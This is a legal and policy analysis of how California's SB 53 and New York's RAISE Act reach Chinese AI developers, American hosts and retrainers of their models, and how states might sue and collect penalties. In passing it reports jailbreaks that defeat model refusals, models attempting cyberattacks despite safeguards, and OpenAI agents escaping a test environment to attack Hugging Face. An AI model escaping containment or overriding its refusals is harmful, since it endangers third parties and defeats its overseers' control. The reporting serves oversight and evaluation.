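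Moonshot AI's licence mostly protects the company's business. A hosting business needs a separate agreement if its corporate group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". The licence does not specifically ban using the model for weapons or hacking, though it includes a general duty to obey the law. That would still satisfy the seventh item, which requires a developer to disclose any restrictions it has but does not require it to impose them.

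The timing and place of publication would need more care. Moonshot first sold access to K3 on 16 July, which was already deployment, so a covered developer would have needed all seven items online that day. The Moonshot AI card cites test scores from 23 July, so this version is later than the launch. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the technical report came out later still, with the weights.

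Both laws also require the developer to publish the document on its own website. A model card can serve as this document, but one posted only on Hugging Face might not be enough, so a cautious company would also post it on its own site.

Older cards from the other two companies have similar gaps, which would not be hard to fix. DeepSeek's January 2025 card for R1 has a contact address and a permissive licence but no list of languages. In its April 2025 card for Qwen3, Alibaba advertises support for more than 100 languages and dialects but doesn't list them.

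A company in the upper tier would also have to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. K3's card has no such summary. In a footnote about a coding test that included cybersecurity tasks, Moonshot disclosed how often Claude and GPT models refused a task or switched to a fallback model, but the card has no results on K3's own safeguards. The cyber results in Neurohive's review would supply part of that summary, but the laws' definition of catastrophic risk also includes biological and other weapons and loss of control.

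### Chinese frameworks for catastrophic risk

Z.ai promised something like a frontier AI framework before either law existed. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, it joined American and other companies in agreeing to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk. It missed the deadline, which was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

In December 2024, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies signed domestic safety commitments that included testing their models for dangers. Those commitments are more general than the frameworks required by SB 53 and the RAISE Act, in which a company must describe its own thresholds and how it responds when a model reaches them.

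A closer match is the framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory published with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets "red lines" for unacceptable risks and "yellow lines" as early warnings. These resemble the tiered thresholds that both laws allow, so a Chinese developer would have a domestic example to work from.

### What federal tests have found

Much of the independent public evidence on dangerous abilities in Chinese models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that by October 2026 its name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CAISI can test open-weight models without a state law, and usually without the developer's help,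 because it can download the weights and run them on its own servers.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals. The American models complied with 8%.

CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the model also did worse in CAISI's private tests than DeepSeek's technical report suggested. Exaggerating a model's general ability would not violate either law's ban on false statements, which covers only catastrophic risk and its management. A developer that falsely claimed its frontier model would not help with cyberattacks could violate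 the ban, and a CAISI test could help prove the claim false.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) provides the clearest contrast with a developer's own disclosures. CAISI tested the model's hacking ability, its safeguards, and whether attackers could hijack it while it worked as an agent. Z.ai had reported no results on any of these. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it refused none of ten tasks that required it to develop an attack on a browser component. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. It did well on hijacking, and none of the publicly known attacks succeeded.

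CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published their first results on Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes K3's attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one could be harder to attack.

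Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was even stronger. Z.ai announced the model in August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). No American state required the delay. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights were due, and found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

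Even if GLM-5.3 had been a frontier model, neither law would have required Z.ai to publish a comparable finding in 2026. New York's law was not yet in force. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, which is below California's threshold, so California would have required only the seven items, none of which concerns hacking. In 2027, Z.ai will probably be above the threshold and would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it deployed a covered model. The public could then learn of a risk before the weights spread, but Z.ai would design the tests itself.

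State reporting could also cover what CAISI can't learn by downloading a model, such as incidents inside a company and the risks of unreleased models. Most of that information would stay confidential. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records requests. The annual reports on incidents, due starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York, must be anonymized and aggregated, so readers may not be able to tell whether any Chinese developer has reported an incident.

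## US companies that host, use or retrain Chinese models

An American cloud company that only runs Kimi or Qwen for its customers generally has no duties under either law for that model, and neither does a business that only uses it, because both laws put their duties on whoever trained the model. It is less clear whether a company that trains a Chinese model further has duties, because neither law specifies whether it must count the original developer's compute as well as its own. This has made no difference so far, because no Chinese model is known to have taken more than 10^26 operations to train, even with an American company's retraining added.

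### Hosts and users

Running a finished model is not training, so if Databricks sold access to a Kimi model above the threshold, Moonshot would owe the transparency report and Databricks would owe nothing. A bank that ran the model on its own server, or a law firm that used it through Databricks, would also owe nothing. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, a commentary on New York's law, likewise concludes that the act does not regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class.

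This leaves a gap in incident reporting. Unlike Moonshot, a host may be able to see how people use a model, because their requests pass through its servers. But the host has no duty to report an incident and could only do so voluntarily, as any member of the public can.

Hosts that train large models of their own may be an exception. Google, for example, has probably trained models above the threshold. Both laws require a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys "a new frontier model", without saying that it must have trained the model, whereas the rule on incidents covers only "its frontier models". The literal wording would require Google, but not Databricks, to publish a report when offering a Kimi model above the threshold. A court would probably avoid that odd result by limiting the transparency rule to a developer's own models. A cautious cloud company could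 comply anyway by copying most of the seven required items from Moonshot's model card.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all added DeepSeek's R1 to their cloud services in 2025. In August 2026 Moonshot was negotiating with the same three companies over hosting Kimi K3, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026). Other American hosts, including Databricks and Fireworks AI, already offer Kimi models. Fireworks AI also rents out the systems needed to retrain them. NVIDIA has a trial version of K3 on its website, with a notice that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed the model. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many hosts, had seven providers of K3 on the day Moonshot published the model's weights, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026).

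In December 2025, OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published one of the better measures of how much Chinese models are used, a study of about a year of OpenRouter's traffic. Chinese open-weight models handled about 13% of tokens in an average week and nearly 30% in some weeks. The study predates K3 and counted traffic worldwide, a little under half of it from the United States. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who switch easily between models, so the share among American businesses as a whole was probably lower.

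### What Moonshot's licence requires

Large hosts have obligations to Moonshot AI under its licence, which requires a host to sign a separate agreement if its group revenue exceeds $20 million. This includes revenue from outside AI, so sales from Amazon's online shop would count. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The requirement also covers derivative works, so a host cannot avoid it by retraining K3 first.

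Moonshot has been using these agreements to ask for up to 30% of what Amazon, Microsoft and Google earn from K3 services, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). The talks were then at an early stage.

If a company builds K3 into its own product, its only obligation is to display the model's name once the product is large enough. Willison notes that Moonshot added only this condition to the standard open-source licence it used for K2.

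These terms protect Moonshot's income and reputation, not public safety. But if K3 were a frontier model, Moonshot could use its agreements to help with the gap in incident reporting, by requiring hosts to tell it about incidents in time for Moonshot to report them.

### Two American models built on Kimi

Cursor, a San Francisco company, makes an AI code editor. It launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026 with a post that did not mention Moonshot's Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. After reports that the model was based on Kimi K2.5, Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a public post and wrote that Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks AI under an authorized commercial partnership (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

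The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes two stages of retraining. Cursor first continued K2.5's pretraining on a large body of data, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. According to eWeek, Cursor has said that about a quarter of the compute used to train the finished model went into the base model. If K2.5 took about 5.9 × 10^24 operations, Cursor added roughly three times as much.

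Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, uses the same base. Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of the total compute at 85%. That figure is less reliable because it does not appear in the text of Cursor's announcement.

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, made a much smaller change to a much larger model. Its Tenet model is Kimi K3 with added reinforcement learning on about 1,750 simulated legal tasks. Harvey says it used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. This training still counts as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, both of which the laws name. Tenet completed almost twice as many tasks as K3 in Harvey's main test.

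Harvey used about 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. At a quarter of that speed, the estimate is:

150 chips × 5.3 million seconds × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.25 ≈ 5 × 10^23 operations

The table uses the earlier estimates for the two Kimi models. The figure for K3 depends on the guess that Moonshot trained the model on 40 trillion tokens.

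| Model | Base model | Base compute | Added compute | Total | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 24% |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 39% |
| Tenet | Kimi K3 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^23 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 26% |

All three are below 10^26 operations however the compute is divided between the companies.

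Harvey has also retrained Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to review documents and a small Qwen model to search a law firm's past work. Cursor, by contrast, announced in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much total compute. If that means ten times Composer 2.5's total, the new model would take about 4 × 10^26 operations, and whoever trained it would be a frontier developer without counting any of Moonshot's compute.

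### Whose compute counts

Suppose a Chinese company trains a base model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights, and an American company then retrains it with another 10^24. The Chinese company is a frontier developer. Whether the American company is one too depends on whether it has to count the operations used to train the base model as well as its own.

The US company that retrains the model is also a frontier developer only if the base model's compute counts toward its total. That would bring the total to 1.21 × 10^26 operations, while the company's own compute is 1% of the 10^26 threshold.

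| American retrainer | With inherited compute | With only its own compute |
|---|---|---|
| $150 million in revenue | Frontier developer | Not a frontier developer |
| $4 billion in revenue | Large frontier developer | Not a frontier developer |

The two revenue figures are realistic. *Implementation beats model training in legal AI*, by the investment research firm Sacra, puts Harvey's annualized revenue at $150 million in November 2025. Sacra's *SpaceX Buys Cursor to Own Coding Stack* estimates that Cursor's annualized revenue had reached $4 billion by May 2026. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026), so SpaceX's revenue now counts toward the total and Cursor's own revenue matters less.

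**The case for counting the original developer's compute** when another company retrains its model starts with the definition of a frontier model, which counts compute from the original training run and from any modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The definition does not require the same company to have done both, and "a preceding foundation model" can be read to include someone else's. Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes. Retraining can add dangerous abilities or remove safeguards, and the company that did it knows best what changed.

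The main argument for counting only a developer's own compute comes from the definition of a frontier developer. A person must have trained a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used ..." enough compute to meet the threshold. In the example, the American company used only 10^24 operations, so it would not qualify under this reading. If anyone who slightly modified a frontier model qualified, the words about the person's own use would add little.

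A state could answer that those words are meant instead to cover a company that has started a training run and intends to finish it. It could also argue that the threshold those words refer to already includes the original run, whoever carried it out. Both answers are possible, but neither fits the phrase "the person has used" well.

The narrower reading also has more sensible consequences. If the base model's training compute counted toward anyone who fine-tuned it, a student who did so for an afternoon would become a frontier developer, with duties to publish a report and tell the state about incidents. The California legislature found that the law should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The annual review of SB 53's definitions is also meant to keep "frontier developer" aimed at companies that are themselves at the frontier, and a company that adds 1% to the training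 compute of someone else's model usually is not.

So the American company in the example is probably not a frontier developer. But the narrower reading could let companies stay below the threshold by dividing a training run between them. If ByteDance trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations in China and a sister company in Singapore added the same amount, neither would reach the threshold alone. Both laws combine affiliates' revenues but not their compute. New York could treat the two companies as a group acting in concert, but California would have to argue that they were really one developer.

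Unrelated companies could reach the same result by accident. A Chinese base model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations and retrained by an American company with another 5 × 10^25 would total 1.2 × 10^26. If the American company's total includes the compute it inherited from the base model, it would be the only frontier developer; otherwise, there would be none. Whether inherited compute counts therefore starts to matter once the combined total passes the threshold, and Cursor's retraining shows that this total can be several times the base model's compute.

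A frontier model must be a foundation model, designed for generality of output, but Cursor describes Composer 2 as a **specialized model** for software engineering. A company that retrains a base model above the threshold could argue that its product is too specialized to fit the definition. The argument is weak if the model keeps most of its general abilities. Accepting it would also exempt some of the models that matter most here, since programming skill is useful in cyberattacks.

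**Outside training services** make it harder to say who trained a model. Fireworks AI's *Post-training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long-horizon legal work* describes Tenet as a collaboration on Fireworks' own training service. Harvey seems the most likely to count as the trainer, because it chose the purpose and supplied the legal tasks. A company that only rented out chips would be unlikely to count as a trainer too, but one whose researchers helped design the training might.

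New York's AI office, which DWT says has broad rulemaking authority, could adopt a rule that holds a retrainer responsible only if its own compute exceeds some fraction of the base model's. In California, the legislature or the courts would have to make such a change.

Whichever reading prevails, customers might not learn that an American product is built on a Chinese model. The seven items in a transparency report do not include the base model's name, so Cursor could have published a complete report on Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi.

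### Incidents involving modified models

If the American retrainer is not a frontier developer, only the Chinese company is left to report an incident involving the retrained model. Governor Hochul addressed this problem in her memo on signing the RAISE Act in December 2025. According to the passage quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, if an unaffiliated third party has modified a frontier model, the original developer's incident report, "if any", may describe the limits of what the developer knows about the incident.

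The memo suggests that Hochul expected the original developer to remain responsible for reporting, even after someone else changed the model. That fits the view that a retrainer does not automatically become a frontier developer. But the words "if any" leave open whether the original developer must report at all. The original developer might argue that the retrained model is no longer one of "its frontier models", the only ones the reporting rule covers.

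The March 2026 text does not include the memo's allowance for limited knowledge, but a developer can probably rely on the general rules instead. The 72-hour deadline starts only when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened, and the report needs only a "short and plain statement" describing it. The act also allows a large frontier developer to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. Moonshot could use that provision to blame a company that had removed K3's safeguards, but not to excuse a failure to report.

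### New York's penalty for "any person"

One provision of the RAISE Act might reach hosts directly. The first subsection of section 1428, on disclosure statements, is addressed to large frontier developers, but the fifth, on penalties, applies if "any person develops, deploys, or operates a large frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure. The act does not define "large frontier model".

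The argument for including hosts is that legislators usually mean different things by different words, and they wrote "large frontier developer" in the first subsection but "any person" in the fifth. A cloud company that runs a Chinese model in New York operates it in the ordinary sense of the word. The fifth subsection also does not specify who must have filed the disclosure. On this reading, if Alibaba trained a frontier model and never filed, a host in New York could face the daily penalty for running it. The undefined term "large frontier model" would then mean a frontier model made by a large frontier developer.

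The argument against applying the penalty to hosts is that the same sentence covers only disclosures "required by this section", and the section, titled "Large frontier developer disclosure", requires them only from large frontier developers. The disclosure must also list everyone who owns 5% of the developer, and a host has no means of doing that for a private Chinese company. The other penalty in the subsection is the developer's unpaid share of the AI office's costs, and a host owes no share.

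The phrase "large frontier model" looks like a drafting mistake that merged "large frontier developer" with "frontier model". Courts are also reluctant to penalize someone under a provision that doesn't clearly describe the forbidden conduct. An ordinary host is therefore probably not at risk under the subsection. The AI office would still help hosts by confirming this in a rule, because the opposite reading is not absurd, and New York may want to use it if a Chinese developer ignores the law.

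### How a law could reach hosts

California already has a law that could serve as a template. Starting on 1 January 2027, AB 853, a 2025 act, bars websites that offer model weights for download from knowingly making available a generative AI system that does not place the required disclosures in its output. These disclosures mark images, video and audio as AI-generated, so the duty matters more for the image and video models that Alibaba and Tencent publish than for Kimi K3, which produces text. Because the duty falls on the website, California can apply it to Hugging Face even if the developer is in Hangzhou.

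A similar rule for frontier models could prohibit a company from knowingly hosting a model for people in the state unless the developer had published its transparency report. To reach most American use of K3, the rule would have to cover cloud companies that sell access as well as websites that offer downloads. The legislature could exempt small hosts with a revenue threshold, as Moonshot does in its licence.

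The main difficulty is that a host cannot check whether the rule applies. A website can test whether an image generator marks its pictures, but it can't measure how many operations were used to train a finished model. If the rule covered only hosts that knew a model was above 10^26 operations, a host could avoid it by not asking. If it also covered hosts that should have known, cautious ones might remove large Chinese models that were well below the threshold. A signed statement of training compute from the developer would be a workable compromise, though a dishonest developer could give a false figure.

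Removal would also be incomplete, because Americans could still download the weights from ModelScope in China. The people most likely to misuse a model would have the least trouble finding one, while businesses like Harvey would lose a cheap alternative to American models. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* notes that Tenet is meant to replace models from OpenAI, one of Harvey's investors.

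Forcing a host to drop a model because its developer had not published a required document might benefit the public little. For a developer below the revenue threshold, the missing document would be the seven-item report, which covers details such as supported languages but nothing about dangerous abilities, so removing the model would be hard to justify on safety grounds.

A narrower duty would require hosts to report critical safety incidents that they discover on their own servers. Hosts would already have the information, and they would not have to judge the developer's paperwork. The objection is confidentiality. Many business customers choose a host because it promises not to read their prompts, and a law firm could hardly accept a host that monitored its clients' documents. Because the duty would cover only incidents that hosts happen to discover, it would not require monitoring, but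 it would give hosts a reason not to look for incidents.

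## Suing a Chinese developer and collecting a penalty

California or New York could probably win a judgment against a Chinese developer that sells its models to people in the state. The state could realistically collect from Alibaba, which has subsidiaries and income in the United States, but collecting from DeepSeek, which serves Americans from China, would be very hard. A developer that has only published weights might avoid the case, because the court may lack jurisdiction over it.

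Suppose that in 2027 DeepSeek sells access to a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. Its corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in 2026, so it is a large frontier developer, but it publishes neither a framework nor a transparency report. If a state attorney general sues, DeepSeek could face penalties of up to $2 million in California or $4 million in New York for the two missing documents.

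### Finding the violation

Neither law provides for routine audits. Anyone can see that a framework is missing from DeepSeek's website, but the state would also have to show that the law required DeepSeek to publish one. That depends on compute and revenue figures that the company may keep secret.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a system in which developers disclose evidence about risks and government bodies check it. The state therefore has little to check if a developer discloses nothing. The report also lists which companies to cover among the choices California still faces in implementing the law.

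An employee might be California's best source of information. According to the State of California's text of SB 53, the law's whistleblower rule covers reports to the attorney general, the only official who can sue for its penalties. According to the New York State Senate's text, New York's act lets the state's AI office consider additional reporting requirements, so the office could ask frontier developers to state their training compute. But a company that claimed to be below the threshold would reply that the act doesn't apply to it.

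### SB 53's first year

By early December 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced no penalty under SB 53 against any company, American or foreign.

The most detailed public accusation is against OpenAI. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged at least three violations. In the framework it published in May, OpenAI promised to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including cyberattacks and loss of control, but it assigned no tiers when it released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law.

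The Midas Project made its case by comparing OpenAI's public documents with each other. Nobody could do that with a developer that had published no framework.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over a July incident in which experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. SB 53 did not cover the attack, as Pho (2026) reported in September in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI, which once opposed the law, had already asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

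The case also shows how much an investigation depends on the company's cooperation. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). But the complaint describes the rest of OpenAI's response as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after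 the Hugging Face hack*).

OpenAI is in San Francisco, so a California judge can order it to hand over more information, but DeepSeek could ignore a subpoena. That may be one reason Bonta has focused on California companies. In September he said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

### Personal jurisdiction over a seller

A court needs personal jurisdiction, or power over the defendant, before it can decide a case. Since *International Shoe v. Washington* (1945), the US Supreme Court has required a company from outside a state to have "minimum contacts" with it. For a company based in China, the claim must also arise from or relate to those contacts. The court also considers whether the company deliberately sought business in the state and whether it would be fair to make the company defend itself there.

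*Ford v. Montana* (2021) made the connection easier to prove. Ford argued that Montana's courts could not hear a case about a fatal crash because it had built and first sold the car in other states. The Supreme Court disagreed because Ford advertised, sold and serviced the same model in Montana. The Court did not require proof that those activities had caused the crash.

*Briskin v. Shopify* (2025) is closer to the situation of an AI service. Brandon Briskin bought sportswear on his phone while in California. He alleged that Shopify, the Canadian company that processed the payment, had put tracking software on his phone and collected his data. Shopify argued that it had not targeted California because it treated Californians like everyone else. But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that California had jurisdiction because Shopify knew the phone was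 there when it acted.

DeepSeek is in a similar position when it sells access to someone in Oakland. It takes payment from a customer whose location it can see, and the lawsuit would concern the model it sold. A suit under SB 53 would normally be in state court. California's courts don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit, but a state statute extends their jurisdiction as far as the Constitution allows.

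In New York, a suit must also fit the state's long-arm statute, which lists when its courts can hear suits against outsiders. The statute covers a company that transacts business in the state or contracts anywhere to supply goods or services there. In *American Girl v. Zembrka* (2024), a doll maker sued a Chinese website that it accused of selling counterfeits. The website had accepted orders and payment from New York, then cancelled the orders and shipped nothing. The federal appeals court in New York held that this was still transacting business. DeepSeek's paid accounts should qualify too. Its free chatbot is a harder case, though an account agreement with a New Yorker is a contract to supply a service, and DeepSeek gets the user's data in return.

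### Personal jurisdiction over a developer that only published weights

Jurisdiction would be much harder to establish if a Chinese laboratory put a frontier model on a public website and did nothing else. California's Supreme Court decided a similar case in *Pavlovich v. Superior Court* (2002). Matthew Pavlovich, who lived in Texas, ran a website that posted the source code of a program for breaking DVD encryption, and an industry group sued him in California. The court held, four to three, that California courts had no jurisdiction over him, even though he knew the program could harm businesses there. He had sold nothing to Californians, and the website only made information available.

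Courts in New York have been similarly reluctant to base jurisdiction on a website. In *Best Van Lines v. Walker* (2007), a man in Iowa had posted criticism of a New York moving company online. The federal appeals court held that publishing a page New Yorkers could read did not by itself count as transacting business in the state.

The RAISE Act can therefore apply to a model even when the court lacks personal jurisdiction over its developer. If a Manhattan bank runs a downloaded model, the model is operating in New York, but the bank's decision to run it does not count as the developer's contact with the state. The Supreme Court has repeatedly held, most recently in *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), that the defendant itself must create the contacts.

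New York could make the unusual argument that a Chinese developer transacts business in the state by repeatedly publishing models through Hugging Face, which is based in New York City. In *Licci v. Lebanese Canadian Bank* (2012), the state's highest court held that a foreign bank transacted business in New York by repeatedly sending money through an account there. The argument is weaker if the model files are stored outside New York and the developer pays Hugging Face nothing.

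Besides publishing weights, Moonshot sells access to its models and has done business with Cursor and Fireworks AI, both in California. A court could rely on those contacts for jurisdiction in a suit over the model they involved, but they would be less useful in a suit over a different model that Moonshot did not sell in the United States.

California and New York would be suing under state law, so each would have to rely on the developer's contacts with that state. Federal courts can sometimes add up a foreign company's contacts with all fifty states, but only for claims under federal law.

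### Serving the papers

The state next has to serve the complaint, meaning deliver it formally. China and the United States belong to the Hague Service Convention, a 1965 treaty for sending court papers abroad. China objects to service by mail, so the state would send a translated complaint to China's Ministry of Justice and wait for the ministry to deliver it, which can take a year or more.

The ministry can refuse if it thinks service would infringe China's sovereignty or security, as it did when Missouri sued the Chinese government over the COVID-19 pandemic. It is less likely to refuse when the defendant is a private company, but China might object to an American state's demand for information about an important AI model.

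The treaty applies to "civil or commercial matters" without defining them. American courts usually treat everything except criminal cases as civil. China could answer that a government seeking a penalty is exercising public power, so the treaty doesn't cover the suit. Putting the claim for an injunction first might make the case look more civil. If the treaty didn't apply, neither would its ban on serving papers by mail, but China's own law forbids foreign authorities to serve papers on its territory without permission.

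A delay need not stop the case. Under the convention, an American court can enter judgment against an absent defendant if the state sent the papers properly, waited at least six months, and made every reasonable effort to obtain proof of delivery. Email would be quicker, but federal judges have disagreed about whether China's objection to service by mail also rules out email.

A contract can avoid the problem. In *Rockefeller v. Changzhou SinoType* (2020), the California Supreme Court upheld notice by courier to a Chinese company because the company had agreed to it in a contract. A state enforcing a statute has no such contract. New York could have required foreign developers to appoint an agent in the state, but the RAISE Act doesn't do so, and it doesn't authorize the contacts named in a disclosure statement to accept a lawsuit. The European Union's AI Act does require foreign providers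 of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, with an exception for some open-source models.

Alibaba has an American subsidiary, so a state might not have to serve papers in China. In *Volkswagenwerk v. Schlunk* (1988), the plaintiff sued a German carmaker and served its American subsidiary. The Supreme Court held that the convention did not apply, because Illinois law allowed service on the subsidiary as the parent's agent and no papers had to go abroad. In *Yamaha v. Superior Court* (2009), a California appeals court likewise allowed service on a Japanese manufacturer through its American distributor.

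Alibaba Cloud US LLC sells Alibaba's models to American customers, so California would have a good argument that this subsidiary can accept legal papers for the company that trained them. New York's courts are stricter and generally want evidence that the parent closely controls the subsidiary. DeepSeek has no known American subsidiary, and Moonshot's customers contract with a company in Singapore.

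### Evidence in China

The training logs and accounts would be in Hangzhou. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since 2021, forbids companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without the Chinese government's approval. In serious cases, a company that violates it can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and lose its business licence.

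An American judge can order the company to produce the data anyway. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a French law of this kind did not take away an American court's power to demand evidence from a French company. Judges weigh how important the evidence is, how specific the request is, whether the evidence is available another way, and the interests of both countries. The state would have a strong case for a narrow request covering total training compute and group revenue, because both determine whether the law applies and nobody outside the company has reliable figures.

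If DeepSeek took part in the case but refused to answer, the judge could treat the disputed facts as proved. In *Insurance Corporation of Ireland v. Compagnie des Bauxites de Guinée* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a judge's presumption that foreign insurers had contacts with Pennsylvania after they refused to produce documents about those contacts. A court could likewise presume that DeepSeek's model had passed 10^26 operations. It might hesitate if the Chinese government had forbidden DeepSeek to answer and the company had made a real effort to get permission.

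American companies hold some evidence too. When Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, began investigating DeepSeek in February 2025, he demanded that Apple and Google hand over their analyses of the app and any documents DeepSeek had given them. Similar demands could establish how many Californians use a model and how much they pay for it, but would provide little evidence of how much computing went into it.

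If DeepSeek did not appear in court, the state could ask for a default judgment. California's courts generally accept the factual claims in the complaint in such cases, while New York's require some supporting proof. Press reports about revenue and an estimate of training compute based on the model's published size might then be enough. The state would still have to show jurisdiction and proper service, because DeepSeek could later challenge the judgment on either ground.

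### Missouri's $24 billion judgment

Missouri's lawsuit against China shows that a default judgment can be worth little. In 2020 the state sued China, several government bodies, the Chinese Communist Party and the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2024 a federal appeals court dismissed most of the case but allowed a claim that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment.

No Chinese defendant came to the trial. In March 2025, a federal judge accepted Missouri's estimate of about $8.2 billion in losses, tripled it and entered a judgment of about $24.5 billion. Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, promised to seize Chinese-owned assets, including farmland.

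By the end of 2025, Missouri had collected nothing. In November it was still asking the State Department to formally notify China of the judgment, which has to happen before the state can seize any assets. Missouri could not easily seize Chinese-owned farmland, because a private company's land does not belong to the Chinese government. In December, the city of Wuhan and two research institutions responded by suing Missouri in a Chinese court for about $50 billion.

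A judgment against DeepSeek would be easier to collect in one respect, because a private company cannot claim a government's immunity. It would also be thousands of times smaller. But the state would have the same difficulty finding property that DeepSeek owns and an American court can reach.

### What a state could seize

Foreign courts would be unlikely to help collect a fine, because courts have long declined to enforce another country's penalties. Chinese courts have enforced some American judgments, starting in 2017 with a Los Angeles judgment in a private business dispute, but they are less likely to enforce a fine owed to an American state. Hong Kong and Singapore follow the English rule against enforcing foreign penalties, which protects Moonshot's Singapore company and the money that Z.ai and MiniMax raised in Hong Kong.

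| Company | Known business or subsidiary in the US | What a state could try to seize | Chance of collecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Alibaba Cloud US LLC | Shares in subsidiaries, cloud income | Good |
| Tencent | Riot Games, a Los Angeles game company | Shares in subsidiaries, game income | Good |
| ByteDance | Minority stake in TikTok's US business | The stake and income from it | Fairly good |
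| Moonshot | Deals with American hosts | Payments owed by those hosts | Uncertain |
| Z.ai and MiniMax | Unconfirmed | Payments from American customers | Uncertain |
| DeepSeek | None known | Customer payments on their way to China | Poor |

A subsidiary is legally separate from its parent, so even against Alibaba, California could not simply take money from the American subsidiary's bank account to pay another company's penalty. The state would have to sue the right company in the group, then seize that company's shares in the subsidiary or money the subsidiary owed that company. It could take the subsidiary's own property only by proving that the two companies were really one.

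Alibaba would probably pay before it came to that. Its shares trade in New York, and it has defended itself in American courts. In 2024 it agreed to pay $433.5 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit in Manhattan. An SB 53 penalty would hurt it much less than a public dispute about whether it obeys court orders.

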